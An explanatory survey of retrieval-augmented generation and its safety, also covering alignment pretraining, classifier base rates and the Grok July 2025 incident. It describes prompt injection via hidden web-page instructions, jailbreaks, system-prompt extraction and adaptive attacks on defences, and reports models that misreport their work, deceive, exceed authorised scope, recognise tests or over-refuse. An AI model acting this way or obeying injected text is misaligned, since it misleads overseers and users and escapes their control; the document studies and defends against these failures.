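If later training only selects among characters and habits that a model learned from its early text, changing that text might have a more lasting effect than later training does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, cite evidence that bad behaviour caused by planted documents can persist after extensive fine-tuning, even when those documents make up as little as 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. Three projects have tried to make good behaviour last in the same way.

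*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) changed how a model first encounters harmful material. The researchers scored web text for safety, rewrote harmful passages to include context and warnings, and added examples of refusals and moral explanations. They also marked harmful passages with a special token so that software could later steer the model away from text likely to lead to that token. Keeping only the safest text was not enough, which fits the finding that some toxic data can make a model easier to correct.

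Maini and colleagues' full method reduced the rate of successful attacks on a model of 1.7 billion parameters from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent on standard safety tests, without lowering its scores on general tests. Some of the gain may come from steering the model rather than from what it learned. They also report that when they later tuned their models on harmless mathematics problems, safety introduced in pretraining held up better than safety added only in post-training.

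*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examines how pretraining text about AI affects a model's behaviour. Much public writing about AI describes machines that deceive or turn on people, and a model trained to play an AI assistant might imitate them. The researchers pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with different amounts of synthetic text about AI systems that behave well or badly, then asked the models what they would do in situations where an AI could act against people's interests. Extra text about badly behaved AI made misaligned choices more common, while extra text about well-behaved AI reduced their rate from 45 to 9 per cent.

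All the models then went through the same kind of post-training, after which the differences between them were smaller but still present. Scores on general tests fell by a few points at most. Adding the text only towards the end of base training gave much of the benefit, so a developer could use the method without repeating all of pretraining. The models' behaviour was mostly tested by having them choose between described actions, which is weaker evidence than watching what they do with real tools.

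Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) adds a stage between pretraining and the usual alignment training, in which the model reads synthetic documents about the specification it should follow and the reasons behind it. The documents contain no example conversations for it to copy. They are meant to shape what the model learns from the examples that come next, since a set of good answers is usually compatible with several motives. The researchers found that the same examples could lead a model towards different broader values, depending on which specification it had read about. In tests where a model acted on its own and could protect itself or its goals by misbehaving, reading about a specification first reduced misbehaviour more than deliberative alignment did. Specifications that explained the values behind their rules worked better than rules alone.

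## How retrieval augmentation works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines search with a language model. It lets an operator give the model recent facts and corrections without retraining it. It can also supply private text, such as a hospital's unpublished prescribing rules. Readers can check an answer against the passage it came from. Facts held in the model's parameters are a poor substitute because both recalling and updating them are still unreliable, according to *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026).

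### From a question to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages. The 2020 system that Lewis and colleagues built on Wikipedia used passages of 100 words. Short passages make the search more precise but can lose context. For example, a passage that begins "Do not take it with diuretics" is of little use if the drug's name is in the previous passage. Developers therefore often split documents at headings or paragraphs, or let neighbouring passages overlap.

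An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Current models use up to about 4,096 numbers, or dimensions. Developers train them on questions paired with relevant passages, so that the vectors of a matching pair point in similar directions. The software stores the passage vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and looks for the passages with the closest vectors.

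The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. Suppose the ibuprofen question has the vector (2, 1, 2), a passage on taking ibuprofen with blood pressure medicines has (1, 2, 2), and a passage on storing tablets has (2, −2, 1). All three vectors have length 3. The first passage scores (2 + 2 + 4)/9, or 0.89, and the second (4 − 2 + 2)/9, or 0.44, so the search ranks the first higher. Doubling every number in a passage's vector would leave its score unchanged, because the score depends only on the vectors' directions.

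Comparing a question with millions of vectors one by one would be slow, so most indexes group or link similar vectors in advance and check only the likely matches. This method occasionally misses a close match.

Many systems also run a keyword search. A standard formula called BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. This helps with names and codes because, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains, compressing a passage into one fixed-size vector loses its exact wording. Two batch numbers that differ by one digit may have almost the same vector, but a keyword search treats them as different words.

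Lewis and colleagues compared vector search with BM25. On questions that people had typed into Google, their system answered 44.0 per cent correctly with vector search and 31.8 per cent with BM25. But BM25 was slightly better for checking claims against Wikipedia, at 75.1 per cent compared with 74.5. They suggest this was because the claims mostly concerned named people and things.

After merging the results of both searches, the software may rerank them. A reranker is a model that processes the question and a passage together, so it can detect details that are lost when the two are encoded as separate vectors. It has to run for each pair of question and passage, so it is too slow for a whole collection but practical for the best hundred or so results.

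Finally, the software copies the top few passages into the prompt, each with a label, and instructs the model to answer from them and cite the labels. Readers can use a citation to find the passage, but the citation doesn't prove that the passage supports the statement or that the model used it.

### The original formula

In the 2020 system, the language model read the passages separately and a formula combined the results:

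p(answer | question) = Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the retrieved passages, usually five or ten. The first factor is the passage's weight, which comes from how well its vector matches the question's. The second is the probability the model assigns the answer when given that passage. If two passages have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the model assigns the answer a probability of 0.9 with the first and 0.2 with the second, the total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69.

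The formula allowed the search to be trained without labels showing which passages were right. The loss was −log p(answer | question), so if the answer above is correct, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. Shifting the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 would raise the probability to 0.76 and reduce the loss to 0.27. Training therefore moved weight towards passages that made correct answers more probable. Within the search, training changed only the question encoder, because changing the passage encoder would have meant recalculating all 21 million vectors. Training the question encoder raised accuracy on the Google questions from 41.2 to 44.0 per cent.

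A second version of the formula recalculated the weight of each passage for every token, so one answer could draw on several passages. In an example about Hemingway, the weight moved to one passage as the model began the title *The Sun Also Rises* and to another as it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first words of each title, the weights evened out, apparently because the model could complete the title from its own parameters. The parameters also helped when the search failed. The system correctly answered 11.8 per cent of the Google questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

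Current systems usually place all the passages in the prompt together, so the model can combine facts from different passages. A formula no longer weighs the passages, so which ones the answer relies on depends on the model. Developers seldom train the retriever and the language model jointly, which lets an operator replace either one without retraining the other.

### A limit on single-vector search

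Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) use a geometric argument in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* to prove that a search with one vector per passage cannot return every possible combination of passages.

Suppose a collection has 100 documents, and any two of them might be the right results for some question. There are 4,950 such pairs. For each pair, there must be a possible question vector that scores those two documents above the other 98, and Weller and colleagues require a gap of at least 0.2 so that small errors don't change the order. If two question vectors pick out different pairs, each has to favour a document that the other ranks lower, so they can't be too close together. A space with d dimensions has room for at most 11ᵈ vectors at the necessary distance. Three dimensions allow 1,331, which is too few, and four allow 14,641, so the search needs at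 least four. In general, for n documents, k right results and a gap of 2γ,

number of ways to choose k documents from n ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

With 10 billion documents and 1,000 right results per question, the vectors need at least 7,137 dimensions, more than current models use. The number needed in practice is even higher. In an experiment that left out the language model and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right results, 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, compared with the calculated minimum of four.

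They also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct descriptions. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20 per cent of the correct descriptions among their top 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. In a version with only 46 descriptions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given all the descriptions at once. Keyword search was more sensitive to wording, however. When the researchers replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by 89 per cent and that of one embedding model by 39 per cent.

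Later work accepts the theorem but disputes how much it explains. Vectors of just 12 dimensions can represent the small version of LIMIT, yet models with thousands of dimensions failed on it. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that embedding models also often do far worse on realistic tests than their document vectors would allow, and attributes this to the difficulty of learning to encode questions. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) analyses the same theoretical setting and concludes that good retrieval does not require high-dimensional vectors. The theorem also covers every possible combination of documents, most of which nobody will ask for. So the limit is real, but poor training probably causes more of the failures users see today.

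A system can get round the limit by giving each text several vectors or by searching more than once. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes collections for which single vectors would need to be exponentially large to rank the documents correctly, while sets of vectors of moderate size are enough.

### Search as a tool

A single search often fails when a question depends on an intermediate fact, such as the active ingredient in a patient's brand of tablets. A model that uses search as a tool can look up that fact first and then search again.

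Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to search. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, had a model write its reasoning and then either a query or a final answer, marked so that software could recognise them. After each query, the software added three passages from Wikipedia to the text and the model continued. The reward depended only on whether the final answer exactly matched the known one, so the model learned to search because searching led to more correct answers.

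A mask excluded the retrieved passages from the loss, just as instruction tuning masks text that the model did not write. Removing the mask lowered the average score from 43.1 to 34.3 per cent.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from versions of Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters. Bamboogle questions require linking two facts.

| Method | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA | Bamboogle |
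|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 18.1 | 40.8 | 12.0 |
| One search before answering | 30.4 | 58.5 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6 | 53.9 | 29.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 43.1 | 63.8 | 43.2 |

The gain over a single search was largest on questions that require linking facts. Some of that gain comes from training on such questions, which the single-search model did not have. But the model trained without search had the same training and scored much lower.

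Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built on this work in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, where they tried a reward that gave partial credit for overlapping words. During training, the model began to leave questions unanswered, because no answer and a wrong answer both earned zero. Deducting 0.1 for failing to answer, and another 0.1 for failing to search, stopped this and raised the average score from 39.1 to 42.9 per cent. The model also did better when they stopped requiring it to write out its reasoning before each step. Their final version scored 44.2 per cent, well above the 40.3 they got by repeating the original training but only slightly above the 43.1 that Jin and colleagues had published.

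Other projects reward the search itself. *SmartSearch* (2026) scores the quality of each query and reports higher accuracy than methods that reward only the final answer. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to recognise when it has too little evidence. By the end of training, the model made more than six different queries per question on average and found more of the relevant passages. Models trained with two rival methods made fewer different queries as training went on.

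According to *PaperSearchQA* (2026), Search-R1 was one of the first two open search models trained with a reward based on the final answer, though closed systems such as OpenAI's Deep Research probably used the approach earlier. Newer models have more tools. The model in *Harness-1* (2026) has up to 40 turns in which it can run five queries at once, search for an exact string, open a full document and check a claim against what it has read. Exact matching is useless as a reward for long reports, so the developers of DR-Tulu, an open model described in *DeepStress* (2026), trained it to write cited answers by scoring them against lists of criteria, which they updated during training.

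*Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) trains on a saved copy of the web and switches to live search only afterwards. This makes results easier to reproduce and keeps an unfinished model off the internet.

### Long prompts and further training

If a model has a large enough context window, an operator can skip the search and put whole documents in the prompt, which often gives better answers. On LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long texts, *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports 58.4 per cent accuracy with full documents and 41.2 per cent with simple retrieval. *LongR* (2026) found that simple retrieval raised a small model's score on the same test only from 33.0 to 34.6. The passages most similar to a question may leave out the context that connects them, and a question about how a contract's clauses interact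 may not resemble any one clause.

Putting full documents in the prompt costs more than retrieval. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), full documents took about 248,000 input tokens per question and cost 11.8 cents, while retrieval took about 8,500 tokens and cost less than half a cent. Long prompts can also reduce accuracy. *Beyond the Context Window* reports a drop of 14 percentage points when the relevant item was in the middle of a 500,000-token prompt. Many collections are also too large to fit in a prompt. The 2020 index, for example, held about 2 billion words.

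Some systems choose between retrieval and a long-context model for each question. The one in *Beyond the Context Window* tried retrieval first and sent 18 per cent of questions on to a long-context model. It scored 56.9 per cent on LongBench v2, close to the score with full documents, and cut the average cost from 8.2 cents to 2.4. The best choice also depends on the task. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) summarises a comparison of 11 models in which long prompts worked better for reasoning and for comparing parts of a document, while retrieval made models better at declining questions that the document did not answer.

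A developer could instead fine-tune the model on the documents, which adds nothing to the prompt. Lewis and colleagues compared their retrieval system with T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model that answered without retrieving documents. T5 answered 36.6 per cent of the Google questions correctly, even after extra training on recalling names and dates. The retrieval system answered 44.5 per cent correctly with a text generator less than a twentieth of T5's size.

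*DKL* (2026) notes that fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model on new documents also makes it worse at following instructions, so developers usually have to repeat the instruction tuning. Developers could instead tune the model on questions and answers about the documents, but *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out that a better score may only mean that the model has learned the format of the answers. When documents are private, a search can check which files each user may read, but a fine-tuned model has no comparable way to keep what it learned from one department's files out of its answers to another department. Fine-tuning makes more sense for teaching a style or a procedure than for teaching facts that change.

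### Where answers go wrong

A wrong answer from a retrieval system can have several causes, which call for different repairs. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the passage | It returns the leaflet for another drug | Share of relevant passages among the top k results (recall@k) |
| The model ignores or misreads the passage | The prompt contains the warning but the answer leaves it out | Accuracy when the prompt contains the necessary passage |
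| The passage conflicts with what the model learned | The leaflet lowers the maximum dose and the model gives the old one | How often the answer changes when researchers alter the fact in the passage |
| The passages are insufficient and the model answers anyway | The leaflet doesn't mention the patient's tablets and the model says they are safe | Share of such questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining |

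A developer who measures only the final accuracy can't tell these apart, and *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) observes that most earlier comparisons measured only that. Each measure can also be misleading alone. When Lewis and colleagues checked claims against Wikipedia, the top ten results included an article containing the evidence 90 per cent of the time, but the search may still have picked the wrong passage from it.

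Conflicts between a retrieved passage and what the model learned in training are the hardest to score, because the right behaviour depends on which is correct. A model should follow a current leaflet over its memory of an old one, but not a passage with an obvious misprint. The 2020 system mostly followed its documents, so its answers about world leaders were usually wrong when its copy of Wikipedia was from the wrong year.

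In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguished errors in reading the retrieved text from errors caused by missing information. They call a context sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer, whether or not that answer is true. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a model can judge sufficiency while a system is in use. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgements on 93 per cent of 115 difficult examples.

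Using these labels, the researchers found that models sometimes gave wrong answers even when the context was sufficient, so better search alone would not remove every error. When the context was insufficient, the models often answered wrongly instead of declining. Retrieval made them less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84 per cent of questions without retrieval and 52 per cent with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 per cent to 19 per cent. The researchers suggest that having any related text makes a model more confident. Models newer than these, which date from 2024, may behave differently.

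The leading models still answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, so refusing all such questions would lose many correct answers. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in others the model supplied the missing fact from its parameters. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence to predict which answers were likely to be wrong, and withheld those. Among the remaining answers, the share that were correct rose by 2 to 10 per cent. Fine-tuning models on examples of "I don't know" worked less well, and the tuned models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. With the withholding method, the operator can also set the threshold, so a hospital could accept more unanswered questions about drugs in return for fewer wrong answers.

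## Unsafe outputs in the deployed system

Developers often test a model's safety by giving it a harmful request and checking whether it refuses. In a deployed system, the model also receives a system prompt, retrieved passages and tool results. Its output depends on all of this text, so a model that refuses a request during testing may answer it once deployed.

### Harmless documents and harmful answers

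*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval on 5,592 questions that a model should not answer. For each question, a keyword search picked five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and the researchers told the model to answer only from those. A classifier then labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval. The rate for Meta's Llama 3 8B rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent, and the number of risk categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from 7 to all 16. Letting the models use their own knowledge as well as the retrieved documents made almost no difference.

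The documents account for only part of this. Two models acting as judges found harmful answers in 5.3 per cent of the sets of paragraphs. The table shows how often five of the models gave unsafe answers.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
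| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Harmful documents had the larger effect, but they were so rare that 82 per cent of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers followed harmless ones.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to a harmful use, for instance by turning an article on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting it. In other cases it added harmful details from its own parameters, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training covers plain questions but not summarising sources. This would fit the finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, since a summary doesn't open like a refusal.

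Gemma 7B seems to be an exception only because it was bad at using documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved text, it was right only 42.5 per cent of the time and often responded that the documents contained nothing relevant. The prompts with documents had different instructions from those without, so some of the effect in the experiment may come from the instructions.

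*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) controlled the documents more closely. It put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered accurately. Accuracy is related to harmfulness but not the same, because some accurate answers were harmless history.

| Model | No documents | A document with the answer | Related documents without it | Random documents |
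|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model gave harmful answers most often when a document contained the answer. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data would not prevent this, since filtered models can still use information from the documents they are given. Harmless documents, which were related to the question but didn't contain the answer, also made some models less safe. Compared with using no documents, Phi-4 gave slightly more harmful answers and Qwen clearly more, while Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave about as many or fewer.

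Random documents produced the fewest harmful answers, which suggests that a long prompt alone doesn't cause the problem. But the number was low partly because the models replied that the documents didn't cover the question. A model that declines for this reason may comply once the search finds documents that do.

Of the five models, Qwen was the third safest without documents and the least safe when a document contained the answer. A developer who tests models only without documents could therefore choose a less safe one for a retrieval system. The study covers only small open models because its questions would have broken the terms of service of commercial ones, and it tested each model only once.

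### Retrieval and fairness

Retrieval can also change how a model treats different groups. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) scored models for unfairness across nine characteristics, including race, age and religion. Lower scores are fairer. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.023 without retrieval, 0.167 with keyword search and 0.431 with Contriever, which searches by comparing vectors. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.335, 0.320 and 0.356. The choice of search method made a large difference for the small model but little for Mistral 7B, which was already unfair without retrieval.

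Filtering the retrieved documents for fairness gave inconsistent results. It cut the Llama model's score with Contriever from 0.431 to 0.060, but raised its score with keyword search from 0.167 to 0.226. In both cases, filtering left the model's answers no more useful than they were without retrieval. An operator would have to test such a filter with the same search method and model used in the deployed system.

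It also helps to know whether the search or the model caused the problem. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) measures the two separately by comparing how prominent women's and men's biographies are in the retrieved passages with how often the answer cites each. If the passages are balanced but the citations are not, the model caused the imbalance. A survey, *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025), reports that this happens.

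### Errors in answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) tested how well AI assistants answer everyday questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, including the BBC, put questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists then assessed more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW (2025).

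The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, such as a missing reference or a claim attributed to a broadcaster that had never made it. The report by the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 31 per cent of answers. The figure was 72 per cent for Gemini and below 25 per cent for each of the other assistants. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated facts, affected 20 per cent of answers, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study*.

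An earlier BBC study found significant problems in 51 per cent of answers to questions about BBC news. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the figure in the new study was 37 per cent. The answers date from mid-2025 and all of these assistants have changed since, so the rates may not describe current versions. The study measured only finished answers, so we can't tell from it how often the search found the wrong article and how often the model misread the right one. Broadcasters also have an interest in how assistants credit their work, though the blind review reduces the risk that they favoured one company.

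A false attribution may be worse for readers than no source, because someone who sees a broadcaster's name beside a claim has less reason to check it.

### Instructions hidden in data

In ordinary software, a programmer can keep commands separate from data. A database that receives a customer's name as a query parameter stores it without executing it, whatever the name contains. A language model, by contrast, receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each part begins, but the model has only a learned tendency to treat the parts differently.

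Prompt injection exploits this. Suppose a web page about painkillers contains an instruction, invisible to human readers, for AI assistants to recommend one brand. A model that reads the page to answer the ibuprofen question may follow it, and the user may never learn why the answer favoured that brand. If the assistant can also send email or open files, an injected instruction could cause it to expose private information.

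One defence is to train the model to rank instructions by source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. Training examples taught the model to follow an instruction from a less trusted source if it was compatible with the operator's, and to ignore it if the two conflicted. They report that resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63 per cent. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, improved by over 30 per cent even though the training had not covered them. The model also refused some harmless requests.

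Such training makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. A low success rate for a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety against someone who keeps trying.

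A second approach limits what can happen if the model is fooled. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe a system of this kind, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts the details the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that breaks a rule. For example, a rule might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from a web page.

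With these protections, the system completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a test of assistants that use tools, a modest drop from the 84 per cent completed by an unprotected system. The guarantee covers only actions, so a page with a false claim about ibuprofen could still lead to a false answer. Someone also has to write sensible rules for every tool.

### The layers around the model

Operators combine several defences because no single one is reliable. The system prompt is the easiest to use, since an operator can change it in minutes, but it only makes some responses more likely than others. An input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, checks the request before the main model runs. It can stop an obviously harmful request early, but it can't check the documents that the search will return. An output classifier checks the finished answer, so it can catch harmful material that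 came from a document or from the main model's parameters.

Ordinary software enforces tool permissions, whatever the model writes. A hospital assistant with read-only access to leaflets can't alter them, even if an injected instruction tells it to. Logs of prompts, retrieved passages, tool calls and answers don't directly prevent failures, but an operator can rarely work out what went wrong without them.

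Classifiers also differ in what they flag as harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three, from Meta, Google and Ai2, on the answers in their study. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was just under 0.5 for two of the three pairs and 0.66 for the third. Google's classifier flagged 33 per cent of the answers about chemical weapons and 0.2 per cent of those about fraud, while Meta's flagged 16 and 15 per cent respectively. Google's classifier uses four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, and none fits fraud well. It would give an operator's customers almost no protection from scams.

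### Why most blocked requests may be harmless

Even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Its classifier blocks 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That amounts to 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of the blocked requests are harmful.

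In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

share of blocked requests that are harmful = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The table applies this formula to a million requests, with s fixed at 95 per cent.

| Harmful requests | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
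|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |

If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the operator wants nine out of ten blocked requests to be harmful, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.01 per cent, or one harmless request in 9,500.

A test set split evenly between harmful and harmless requests hides the problem, because about 99 per cent of the requests the same classifier flagged would be harmful.

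Blocking 1 per cent of harmless requests may be less acceptable than it sounds, because these false alarms don't fall evenly across users. A nurse who asks about overdoses all day may trigger them constantly, while someone planning a holiday will almost never trigger one.

To reduce false alarms, the operator could pass the 10,940 flagged requests to a slower, more accurate model instead of blocking them immediately. If that model confirmed 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, the system would block about 900 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. It would miss about 50 more harmful requests than the first classifier alone, but raise 9,500 fewer false alarms. In practice the second model might do less well, because the harmless requests that the first classifier wrongly flags are probably the hardest to classify.

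### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that people can call on in public posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, which had accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

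xAI's engineers found the cause through ablation, which means removing or changing one part at a time to see whether the fault goes away. They traced the behaviour to three instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. When a thread already contained hate speech, Grok continued in the same spirit. An instruction to match someone's tone would be harmless in most conversations, which may be why nobody had seen it as a danger.

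xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, and that other services using its models were unaffected. The company normally tests a new model alone and then tests it again once it is connected to X with its system prompt. But this update changed the prompt without changing the model, and either it bypassed those tests or they failed to catch the problem. Afterwards xAI deleted the instructions, reran the posts that had set Grok off, and added checks before release. It also said that it would publish the chatbot's new system prompt.

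This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't fully verify it. Fortune (2025) reported that week on another change to Grok's system prompt, which instructed the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The model's training may also be partly responsible, since the instructions didn't ask for praise of Hitler and a model trained to refuse more reliably might have followed them without producing any. Still, the parameters were the same on 8 July as the day before, so a few lines of text were enough to force the developer to switch off a model that had passed its tests.

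### Tests before release

Developers report many of their safety tests in a system card, a document published with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) covers refusals of harmful requests, jailbreaks in single messages and long conversations, prompt injection, health advice, and answers for users under 18. It also reports tests of tool use, including whether the model respects restrictions and warnings, and how honest it is with the user when its search tool is broken. OpenAI also tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with its own staff's coding work. Outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute, ran further tests.

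Later that month OpenAI decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal's report didn't name.

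The same model was better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain described a trade-off between an agent that pushes through obstacles and one that stays within its permitted scope. Reinforcement learning could plausibly produce both changes. If the reward depends on completing the task, a run that ignores a restriction and succeeds gets a higher reward than one that stops to ask permission. OpenAI has said only that it will investigate the cause. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that the company plans to keep the underlying model and continue the reinforcement learning. This suggests that OpenAI expects later training to fix the problem, though not necessarily that reinforcement learning caused it.

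A developer can start tracing a fault like this as xAI did, by repeating the failed test with parts of the prompt removed. If removing a document or an instruction makes the fault disappear, the cause is probably in the prompt. If the fault remains, the developer can run the same test on the versions of the model saved after each training stage. For instance, the larger Olmo 3 Instruct lost 3 points on safety during DPO, according to Ai2's published scores. But the stage where a fault first appears may only have brought out something the model learned earlier. To confirm the cause, the developer has to repeat the stage without the suspected data or reward, which is expensive for a large model. Outsiders can attempt all of this with Olmo 3, but not with GPT-6.1 Astra, because its intermediate versions are private.

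A later OpenAI release shows that models can pass the tests and still have faults. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found them less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

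Tests on the model alone can also mislead in the other direction. When An and colleagues optimised jailbreaks against Llama 3 8B without documents, most of them failed once the system added retrieved passages. Attacks developed with the documents in place worked better, so a developer who reused the old attacks to test a retrieval system would overestimate its safety.

### When use becomes training data

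Deployment also produces data for the next round of training. An operator logs conversations, and some users rate the answers. Staff or other models then select examples, remove personal details and sort them. A real question can become a prompt for instruction tuning, a rated answer half of a preference pair, and a missed attack an example for a classifier. OpenAI built InstructGPT largely on its customers' requests, and Ai2 used people's conversations with ChatGPT. Failures can also become tests. For example, the GPT-6 Astra system card measures hallucination partly on cases that users flagged.

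Training on user logs makes the training data resemble what people ask for, but users' feedback is a poor guide to what is good for them. Users can rate whether they liked an answer, but often not whether it was true, and thumbs-up data probably contributed to the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Few people rate anything, and those who do may differ from everyone else. A coordinated group could also rate answers dishonestly to push a model towards the group's views. Logs also contain people's health worries and other secrets, which a model might memorise if attempts to remove personal details fail.

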